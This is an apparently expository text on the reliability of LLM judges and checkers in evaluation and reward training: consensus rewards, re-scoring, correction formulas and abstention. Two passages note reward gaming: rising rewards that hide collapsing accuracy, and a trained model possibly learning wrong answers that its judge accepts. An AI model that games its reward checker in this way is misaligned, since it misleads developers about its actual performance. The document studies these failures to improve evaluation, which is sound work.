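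Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In the earlier table, the five answers to the dice question were 1/11 three times, 1/12 once, and the correct answer, 1/6, once. If matching the consensus earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, each 1/11 gets A = 0.82, while 1/6 gets A = −1.22. Training on this wrong consensus therefore makes the model less likely to give the correct answer in future, whereas using USC only to select an answer would spoil just one reply.

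*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compares USC with other training signals that need no reference answers. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to interpret people's behaviour and preferences, then tested it on new questions. The table gives scores averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Before training | USC | Model judges its answers | Comparing evidence |
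|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (people's intentions) | 55.3 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MOSEI (feelings) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 63.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| PrefEval (users' preferences) | 44.7 | 41.4 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

Training with USC improved results on two tests and worsened them on the other two. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method. For each pair of different answers, an unchanged copy of the original model lists evidence that would favour one over the other, then looks for that evidence in the input. For example, if "nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, the model might check whether the speaker's tone fits the words. How often an answer occurs does not affect its score.

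This method also relies on the model's own judgement, so the better results didn't require a stronger checker. But it didn't reliably correct a wrong consensus. When USC had chosen a wrong answer over a right one, the method gave the right one a higher reward 56% of the time on UR-FUNNY and 51% on MOSEI.

Gupta and Joshi describe similar risks in studies that used a plain majority vote as the reward. Early in one training run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly gets no reward. This helps explain how one maths model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a competition test without any reference answers.

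In longer training, the model's answers become more alike, and this protection disappears. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. In a third, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Rewards rose in both runs, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

A small amount of outside information can prevent much of this damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reference answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random. In another, majority answers had to pass a formal proof check in Lean, and the trained models did almost as well as models trained with reference answers. One model averaged 35.40 with the Lean check and 35.56 with reference answers.

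## Re-scoring with a stronger external checker

When a model has marked its own answers, a developer can test the results by having a stronger model mark the same answers. A conclusion that holds under both checkers is less likely to come from a weakness of the first one. The test usually costs much less than a new experiment because the answers already exist.

### Changing only the checker

1. Save every candidate with its question, its reference answer and the final answer extracted from it. Don't sample any new candidates.
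2. Give the new checker the same pairs of answers, with the same prompt.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the verdicts. This includes the right-or-wrong labels, and also the votes if the old checker decided which candidates counted as equal.
4. Compare the labels, the absolute scores and the rankings separately.

If the prompt or the samples change along with the checker, a difference in the scores can't be attributed to the checker alone. If the old checker's verdicts can vary between runs, it should also mark the same answers a second time. A checker whose verdicts change on 2% of the answers between runs will disagree with almost any other checker at least that often, so a 3% disagreement with the new checker would mean little.

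The comparisons in step 4 can give different results. Let u be the share of answers whose label changes from wrong to right under the new checker, and d the share whose label changes from right to wrong. The two checkers disagree on u + d of the labels, but the score changes by only u − d. If u = 6% and d = 5%, then 11% of the labels change and the score rises by one percentage point.

A ranking changes only if the scores move by different amounts. If method A leads method B by three points and both gain six, A keeps its lead. If A gains one point and B gains six, B moves two points ahead.

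### Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second checker

Iwase and colleagues re-scored their answers in this way to test a method called prefix consistency. The method keeps the first 75% of a candidate's text, has the model regenerate the rest, and checks whether it reaches the same final answer. Correct answers recur more often than wrong ones, so a vote can give more weight to answers that recur.

In the main experiment, the models marked their own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then re-marked the answers of four open models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The questions came from FrontierScience-Olympiad and two maths competitions, HMMT February 2026 (33 problems) and Brumo 2025 (30 problems). Each model produced 128 candidates per question, so Sonnet re-marked 83,456 original answers, plus the rewritten endings.

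The researchers used AUROC to measure how well prefix consistency separates right answers from wrong ones. For one question, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. They averaged it over all questions that had both right and wrong candidates. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

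For prefix consistency with one rewrite per candidate, this works out as

AUROC = (1 + r_C − r_W) / 2,

where r_C is the share of right answers that come back and r_W the share of wrong answers that do. When GPT-OSS-120B checked its own science answers, r_C was 66.0% and r_W was 22.3%, which gives 0.719.

They compared prefix consistency with several rival signals, most of which measure the model's own confidence. When the models checked themselves, prefix consistency beat the best rival in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set and lost in the other three. Using Sonnet as the checker changed none of these outcomes. The table shows the combination whose margin changed most and the two with the closest results.

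| Model and questions | Self-check: prefix | Self-check: best rival | Margin | Sonnet: prefix | Sonnet: best rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-30B, science | 0.631 | 0.524 | +0.107 | 0.733 | 0.527 | +0.206 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 0.698 | 0.728 | −0.030 | 0.711 | 0.722 | −0.011 |
| Nemotron2-9B, HMMT | 0.648 | 0.635 | +0.013 | 0.648 | 0.639 | +0.009 |

In the last two rows, the margin with Sonnet as the checker was about 0.01 on a test of 33 problems, so a different set of problems could easily have reversed it. In the other ten combinations, the margin was at least 0.03 with either checker. The 12 results are also not independent, because all four models answered the same three sets of questions.

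The ranking of the rival methods was slightly less stable. For Nemotron3-30B on HMMT, the best rival changed from the model's average confidence near the end of its text with self-checking to the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is correct with Sonnet as the checker. Comparing prefix consistency only with the best rival does not show such changes.

Iwase and colleagues also compared the accuracy of four voting methods when each could generate the same amount of text. On the maths problems, the results under the two checkers were almost identical. On the science questions, every method scored higher under Sonnet by a roughly constant amount, and the vote weighted by prefix consistency still led wherever it had led under the original checker.

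### Labels changed more than rankings

On the two maths sets, Sonnet's labels differed from each model's own labels in fewer than 4% of cases. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, they differed in roughly 9% to 17%. Re-scoring with Sonnet raised single-sample accuracy there by up to nine points for three of the four models.

The researchers attribute this to Sonnet recognising more equivalent forms of the same answer. That fits the difference between the subjects, because the science answers can be worded in more ways.

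But the explanation covers only the answers whose labels changed from wrong to right. For GPT-OSS-20B, 8.6% of the science labels changed while accuracy moved by no more than one point, so about 4% of all the answers must have changed from wrong to right, and about 4% from right to wrong. The answers that Sonnet newly rejected could be wrong, or they could be right answers that it failed to recognise. The comparison includes no human labels, so it can't show which.

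Two figures for the maths sets appear inconsistent. Iwase and colleagues report that accuracy differed by up to six points between the checkers, although fewer than 4% of the labels changed. Changing 4% of the labels could move accuracy by at most four points, even if every change went in the same direction. Either one of the figures is wrong or they cover different sets of answers.

### Comparing methods and comparing models

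Re-scoring gives good evidence that the advantage of prefix consistency doesn't depend on each model checking its own answers. It gives much less reason to trust the absolute scores, and a little algebra shows why.

Let s be the true accuracy of a method and b the checker's net error, which is positive if the checker accepts too much and negative if it rejects too much. The reported accuracy is s + b. If the same checker marks methods A and B on the same model's answers, and its net error is the same for both, the reported difference is

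(s_A + b) − (s_B + b) = s_A − s_B,

so the error cancels. The roughly constant rise on the science questions suggests that this assumption was close to true there.

The error doesn't cancel when someone compares two models that each checked themselves, because the reported difference includes b₁ − b₂, the difference between the two checkers' net errors. Under self-checking, a single answer from GPT-OSS-120B was marked right on 33.8% of the science questions, compared with 29.5% for Nemotron3-30B. The 4.3-point gap is less than half of the largest change that Sonnet's marking produced. To rank models, a developer should therefore use the same checker for all of them.

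Even comparisons on one model's answers need care, because here the checker is also part of the method being tested. Prefix consistency uses it to decide whether a rewritten answer equals the original. If the checker treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different, it records that a right answer did not come back. If 70% of right answers come back and the checker misses a tenth of these matches, the recorded rate is 63%.

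Iwase and colleagues used the stronger checker to regroup the answers as well as relabel them. On the science questions, AUROC for prefix consistency rose by between 0.011 and 0.102, while the best competing method's rose by only 0.003 to 0.026. Some of prefix consistency's larger gain probably comes from better matching of answers rather than fairer marking. A developer using a small model for the matching should expect results closer to the self-checked ones. Keeping the old groups and replacing only the right-or-wrong labels would separate the two effects.

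Another safeguard is to use a test that needs no model checker, such as AIME 2025. On AIME, prefix consistency was the best signal for three of the five models in the main experiment, compared with 12 of the 15 combinations in which each model checked itself. Its advantage therefore doesn't require a model checker, but the evidence for it is weaker on AIME than on the other question sets.

Agreement between two checkers also doesn't prove that either is right, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Self-preference is less of a concern in this experiment because the checker received only two short final answers, with no reasoning whose style it might favour.

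### How far a different judge can move a score

If a program grades some answers first and a model judges the rest, switching to a different judge can change only the scores of the answers the program didn't grade. Let ρ be the fraction of all answers that go to the judge, and let δ be the difference between the two judges' acceptance rates on those answers. Switching judges then changes the total score by ρδ.

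Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers reach the judge. If one judge accepts 50% of them (100 answers) and another accepts 75% (150 answers), the total scores differ by 50 answers out of 1,000, or five percentage points. If no two judges' acceptance rates on these answers differ by more than 25 points, switching judges can change the total score by at most 0.20 × 25 = 5 points.

*WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation for problems drawn from research papers on wireless communication. Most of the problems ask for missing parts of an equation or for a whole equation. In an early test with 800 problems, a program compared the letters of multiple-choice answers and checked the other answers for exact matches after removing differences in spacing and typesetting. Three language models then each judged the answers that the program couldn't settle. The table shows the percentage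 of those answers that each model accepted.

| Model that answered | Answers left for the judge | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Largest change in total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 270 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 62.2 | 7.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 183 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 67.8 | 3.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 293 | 41.6 | 45.1 | 66.9 | 9.3 points |

The most lenient and the strictest judge were 25.3 points apart on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, a difference of 74 answers, or 9.3% of all 800.

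The last column is the largest difference in the total score among these three judges. Li and colleagues call it a conservative upper bound, but a fourth judge could make the difference larger. The only bound that holds for every possible judge is ρ, because one judge could accept all the unsettled answers and another could reject them all. For Claude Sonnet 4, that would be a difference of almost 37 points.

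Most of the spread comes from Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted far more answers than the other two judges. Switching between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash changes the total score by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. The choice of judge therefore affects the score a lot when Haiku is one of the options. The study has no human verdicts on these answers, so it can't show whether Haiku was too lenient.

The three models rank in the same order under both judges, but the gaps between their scores change. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Haiku as the judge adds 9.3 points to Claude Sonnet 4's score but only 3.4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The gap between them therefore changes by almost six points, which could have erased a smaller lead.

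Two judges can also accept the same share of answers while disagreeing about which ones. If each accepts 100 of the 200 unsettled answers but only 60 answers are in both sets, they disagree on 80 answers and δ is still zero. The calculation bounds the change in the total score, not the number of wrong labels, so anyone who uses the individual labels, for example to choose training data, has to compare the two judges' labels answer by answer.

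A developer can reduce the judge's effect on the score by having a program grade more of the answers. Halving ρ halves the possible change in the score for the same δ. The program must be reliable, though, because its mistakes stay the same whichever judge is used, so re-scoring won't reveal them.

The benchmark's main results use a different set-up, in which GPT-4.1-mini judges every answer. There ρ is 100%, so the range of 3.4 to 9.3 points doesn't directly apply. GPT-4.1-mini also judged its own answers and scored 89.6%, just behind GPT-5.2-chat at 90.8%. This 1.2-point gap is too small to rank the two models without a second judge.

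A second judge would be even more useful for the models that Li and colleagues trained, because a judge from the same GPT-4.1-mini family supplied the training reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.9%, about 25 points more than a model of the same size trained on general maths problems. Much of that gain is probably real, but the model may also have learned to write wrong answers that this judge accepts, since training rewarded any answer the judge accepted. Re-scoring with a judge from another family would show how much of the gain remains.

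### When the judge is also one of the models tested

A judge of written reasoning usually has to assess every step, so a program can't do part of the checking first. *Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school-level science and maths questions that come with an image. GPT-5.4 judged the reasoning of five models, including itself.

The judge compared each solution with a list of reference steps. Recall is the share of reference steps that the solution covers, and precision is the share of the solution's own steps that are valid. The step score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R). For example, if a solution covers eight of ten reference steps and six of its own eight steps are valid, its recall is 0.80, its precision is 0.75 and its step score is about 0.77.

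GPT-5.4 had the highest step score in every subject. If it favoured its own reasoning, that could explain part of its lead. The final answers provide a check because most of them don't need a judge. About nine in ten are numbers, which count as right if they are within 1% of the reference. The table shows GPT-5.4's lead over the next-best of the five models on step scores and final answers, in percentage points.

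| Subject | Lead in step score | Lead in final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21.8 | 25.5 |
| Physics | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| Chemistry | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Biology | 23.2 | 18.7 |
| Computer science | 26.0 | 28.3 |

Biology is the only field where the lead is larger when GPT-5.4 is the judge. The two measures have different scales, so small differences between the columns mean little, but self-preference is very unlikely to explain leads of this size. A large lead is also unsurprising because the other four models are much smaller, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

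Closer results need more caution. In physics, InternVL3.5-8B had a step score of 76.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B had 75.9. Neither model judged the steps, so self-preference doesn't affect the comparison. But if the judge matches one model's style of writing steps to the reference more easily, that alone could produce the 0.7-point gap.

GPT-5.4's own scores, such as 92.2 in physics, could also be a few points too high. Re-judging its steps with a strong model from another company, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, tests for this directly. The new judge should also re-judge the other models' steps, because it may be stricter with every model, which would lower GPT-5.4's score even without self-preference. If GPT-5.4's score falls by four points and the others fall by three on average, only the extra point could be due to self-preference. Azmi and colleagues gave the judge a reference solution, which makes self-preference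 less likely because the judge can compare each step with the reference instead of relying on its own view of the problem.

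## Measuring the checker's errors and correcting the score

Re-scoring with a second model shows which verdicts are in doubt, but not which checker is right. Settling that requires labels from a more reliable source, usually people who know the subject. Marking every answer by hand costs too much, so a developer has people mark a sample, estimates the checker's two error rates from it, and uses those rates to correct the score for all the answers.

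### Auditing the checker with human labels

1. Group the answers by the model that wrote them and by the difficulty of the question, and draw some at random from every group.
2. Take only one answer to each question where possible.
3. Remove the model's name and the checker's verdict.
4. Have two people mark each answer separately, using the same definition of a right answer that the checker received. Have a third person settle disagreements.
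5. For each model, calculate the false acceptance rate from the answers that people marked wrong, and the false rejection rate from those they marked right.

A checker's error rate can vary greatly with question difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that had no reference answers and rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of questions, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An audit of mostly easy questions would have missed this. If the audit sample has a larger share of hard questions than the full set, the developer has to weight each difficulty group by its share of the full set when calculating overall error rates.

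Several answers to one question give less information about a checker's errors than the same number of independent answers. The same survey reports a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. By the formula for effective votes given earlier, those eight answers are worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7 independent ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It dealt with a related problem by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs when calculating its intervals.

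People grading the answers may lean towards the checker's verdict if they see it, which would make the checker look more accurate than it is. Dropping the answers that people disagree about can have the same effect. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports error rates for a program that detects false claims in financial text. For the subtlest kind of claim, the rates are based on 110 cases and exclude 40 on which the two annotators disagreed. The excluded cases were probably harder for the program too, so its real error rates are likely to be higher than reported.

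Having people mark equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers distorts both of the checker's error rates, unless each group is weighted by its actual size. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the checker accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. It then accepts 690 answers and rejects 310. If people mark 100 answers from each group and the results aren't weighted, the estimated false acceptance rate is about 10% instead of 20%, and the estimated false rejection rate is about 20% instead of 10%.

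### How precise the error rates are

If a checker accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers, the standard error of that 20% rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. If the audit were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width requires testing the checker on four times as many wrong answers.

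Finding wrong answers can take a lot of work. If a model is right 90% of the time, people have to mark about 1,000 of its answers to find 100 wrong ones.

The usual formula also fails when a checker makes no mistakes in the audit. If it accepts none of 50 wrong answers, the formula gives a confidence interval of zero width. But a checker with a false acceptance rate of 6% would still make no mistakes in such an audit about 5% of the time.

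### How the errors change a score

Let p be the true accuracy, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. The checker accepts a share 1 − r of the right answers and a share a of the wrong ones, so the measured score is

m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

Collecting the terms with p gives m = a + p(1 − r − a), and solving for p gives

p = (m − a) / (1 − r − a).

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

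The language-model checker described earlier has error rates of a = 33.6% and r = 16.2% on MATH-500. With this checker, a model with a true accuracy of 50% gets a measured score of 0.5 × 0.838 + 0.5 × 0.336, or about 59%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% gets about 74%. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 15 because the checker multiplies every gap by 1 − r − a, which is 0.502 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

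The same checker overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. The two errors cancel when a model's true accuracy p equals a / (a + r), which is about 67% here.

The correction sometimes gives an impossible result. With these rates, a measured score of 30% corrects to −7%. This can happen because the samples are small or because the error rates were measured on answers unlike the ones in the test.

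### A reversed ranking

Suppose model A is right on 70% of questions and model B on 72%. The checker accepts 95% of the right answers from both models, but it accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and only 10% of B's. This could happen if the checker shares some of A's misunderstandings. The measured scores are

A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%

B: 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 71.2%

and the worse model comes out ahead.

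Correcting both scores with the same average error rates widens A's false lead. With a false acceptance rate of 15% for both models, the corrected scores are 71.9% and 70.3%, a gap of 1.6 points instead of 1.3. Recovering the true scores of 70% and 72% requires using each model's own error rates.

In practice, a developer can only estimate those rates. With 100 wrong answers from each model, uncertainty in the false acceptance rates alone makes A's corrected score uncertain by about 3 points either way and B's by about 2, so an audit of this size leaves the ranking undecided.

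### Intervals for a corrected score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the uncertainty from the audit with the uncertainty from the test itself. If the checker marks n answers and the audit contains n_w wrong and n_r right ones, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

√[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/n_w + p²r(1 − r)/n_r ] / (1 − r − a).

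Marking more answers with the checker shrinks only the first term. When the checker is weak, 1 − r − a is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the interval very wide.

Lee and colleagues give an example with a = 30% and r = 10% in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the measured score in that example is 30%, the same as the false acceptance rate, so the corrected accuracy is zero, and the method narrows the interval by cutting off the part below zero. With a measured score of 70%, the corrected accuracy is 67%, and their formula gives an interval about 16 points wide from 200 labels (100 right answers and 100 wrong ones). An interval less than 10 points wide would then require about 540 labels.

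A developer could also ignore the checker and report the share of right answers in a random sample marked by people. If the checker's two error rates are equal, the corrected score is more precise than the human-marked share only when the checker is right at least 85% of the time, even if it marks an unlimited number of answers. A checker that is right 90% of the time helps only when the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies, and none was good enough to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

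### Starting from the human labels instead

A correction called PPI++ (PPI stands for prediction-powered inference) starts from the human average and uses the checker only to adjust it:

corrected score = h + λ(c − c′),

where h is the share of labelled answers that people marked right, c′ is the share of the same answers that the checker accepted, and c is the share it accepted among the unlabelled ones. Suppose people mark 70% of a sample right, and the checker accepts 74% of the sample but 71% of the rest. The sample was probably slightly easier than the rest, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate falls to 68.5%.

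The method sets λ to make the result as precise as possible. If the checker is useless, λ goes to zero and only the human average remains, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena. The study used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 comparisons each, treated 10% of the human votes as known, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen. The intervals for the uncorrected scores were unreliable and in some cases never contained the true value.

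However, the 41 to 49 known votes alone would give an interval of at most about 24 to 26 points. PPI++ was much better than the other correction, but these judges were so weak that using them gained nothing over the human votes alone.

The Rogan–Gladen formula has one advantage over PPI++ in that it needs only the checker's error rates, not labelled answers that are typical of the model under test. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the labelled answers are right more or less often than the test answers, provided the checker's error rates are the same for both. A developer might therefore hope to label one model's answers and reuse the error rates for every later model.

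### A test on maths and biology questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels.

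To measure the judges' errors, Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions, 430 in maths and 239 in biology. The design that needed the fewest labels used labels for Qwen's answers only and applied the resulting error rates to both models. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Labels (maths / biology) | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
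|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | none | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | 430 / 239 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | 860 / 478 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | 430 / 239 | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | 860 / 478 | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

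With shared rates, the correction made the comparison worse than no correction in both subjects. Gemma 4 as the judge gave the same pattern.

The largest problem in biology was false rejection. Mistral Large rejected 25.4% of Gemma 3's right answers but only 1.2% of Qwen's. Gemma 4 rejected 25.4% of Gemma 3's and 2.5% of Qwen's, so bias towards its own model family can't explain the difference. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because an answer counted as right whenever its letter matched the key. A judge that rejected a lucky guess with bad reasoning was therefore counted as making an error.

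If a developer corrects model A's score with model B's rates, the resulting error is

[(1 − p_A)(a_A − a_B) − p_A(r_A − r_B)] / (1 − r_B − a_B).

For Gemma 3 in biology, this comes to about −46 points. Its estimated accuracy in the study was 24.4%, but its true accuracy was 76.6%.

PPI++ worked well in maths but overstated Gemma 3's lead in biology by about 10 points, probably because of an unlucky split. The published intervals for the error rates imply that Gemma 3 led by roughly 13 points in the labelled third, compared with 4.8 in the rest. With such weak judges, PPI++ gives an estimate close to that from the labelled sample alone, including its sampling error. Every biology estimate used the same split, so these results are weak evidence against the method.

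Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J for each model and the difference between the two values before trusting a corrected comparison. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the intervals for the difference included zero. Even so, using shared error rates in maths produced a false lead for Qwen.

A checker can also have a similar J for two models while making different errors on each. Suppose it accepts 30% of A's wrong answers and rejects 10% of its right ones, and these rates are reversed for B. J is 0.6 for both, but if both models are right 70% of the time, A scores 72% and B scores 52%. Fiedler's engineering questions showed a similar problem. Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, but the interval for the difference in J included zero. The uncorrected scores showed a lead of 9.3 points when the true lead was 1.2. A developer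 should therefore compare each error rate directly between the models.

A checker's scores for two models can be far too high even when the difference between them is nearly right. With Mistral Large as the checker, Gemma 3 scored 72.3% on law questions and Qwen scored 69.8%, a lead of 2.5 points. The true lead was 2.6 points, but the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%.

These corrections assume that the developer fixes in advance how to choose the comparisons. If early results determine which models to compare next, as in some public rankings, the standard confidence intervals may be invalid. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to that case.

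### When to let the checker abstain

Correcting the score does not correct the individual wrong verdicts. When individual verdicts matter, the checker can abstain on doubtful answers and leave them for a person to judge.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed a method for judges that choose the better of two answers. The judge sees the pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities it gives to the same answer. If the average is q, the uncertainty is

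s = −[q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)],

which is highest at q = 0.5. Suppose a judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes first. It seems confident each time, but the average for either answer is 50%, so the method treats the verdict as a coin toss.

A set of human-labelled pairs then determines how much uncertainty to allow. For a target error rate α, the method picks the highest threshold at which

wrong verdicts kept ≤ α × verdicts kept − 1.

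With a target error rate of 10% and 200 verdicts kept, at most 19 may be wrong. This is one fewer than 10% of 200, which leaves a safety margin for the next, unseen case.

Badshah and colleagues say this guarantees that the error rate stays within the target on average, provided new pairs resemble the labelled ones. Their proof assumes that the expected loss is the same on the labelled pairs as on a new pair, even though the method fitted the threshold to the labelled pairs. Their experiments support the claim better. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 24.5% of pairs when it had to decide them all. With a 10% target, it decided 54.3% of the pairs and was wrong on 9.8% of those. Qwen2.5-7B also met the target, but decided only 24.6% of the pairs.

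Repeating the same question was a poor way to find doubtful verdicts. A judge with a fixed bias can give the same wrong verdict each time. Badshah and colleagues sampled five verdicts per pair from two Qwen judges and used the share that agreed with the majority as a confidence score. Its AUROC was at or below 0.5, the level of an uninformative score, in five of six tests. SCOPE's measure scored between 0.69 and 0.81. The comparison isn't exact, because the majority verdicts were also more accurate and so left a different set of errors to find.

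Agreement between a judge's verdicts was more useful when the prompt changed. Checking whether the judge chose the same answer in both orders gave an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.77 across four judges and three benchmarks. The judges' stated numerical confidence was no better than chance.

About 200 labelled pairs gave most of the benefit, but they have to come from the same kind of task as the pairs being judged. When Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on an easier benchmark and used it on harder ones, the error rate reached 15% to 20% instead of 10%. Mistakes in the human labels made the method leave too many pairs undecided. With 10% of the labels flipped, Qwen2.5-7B decided only 1.5% of the MT-Bench pairs.

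SCOPE doesn't cover right-or-wrong verdicts on single answers, because there is no order to swap. Its threshold rule could work for these verdicts with another measure of uncertainty, but a developer would have to test it first.

Abstention also affects the score, because the answers the checker does decide are usually the easy ones. Suppose a checker decides 600 of 1,000 cases and finds 80% of those answers right. If people mark a random sample of the other 400 and find 45% right, the overall score is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 45% = 66%, before any correction for the checker's errors. Reporting only the 80% would be misleading, especially if the checker abstains more often on one model's answers than on another's.

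### What to report

This list draws on the recommendations of Fiedler and of Gupta and Joshi. A report of model-judged results should state:

- what counts as a right answer, and whether the scores are uncorrected or corrected by a named method
- the checker's name, version, settings and full prompt, including whether it saw a reference answer
- how many answers people marked for each model and difficulty level, and how they settled disagreements
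- both error rates for each model, with intervals
- whether each correction used the model's own error rates or shared ones
- an interval for every score and every difference between models, and which sources of uncertainty it includes
- how often the checker abstained or gave an unreadable verdict for each model, and what happened to those answers
- where to find the answers, verdicts and human labels, so that others can re-score them
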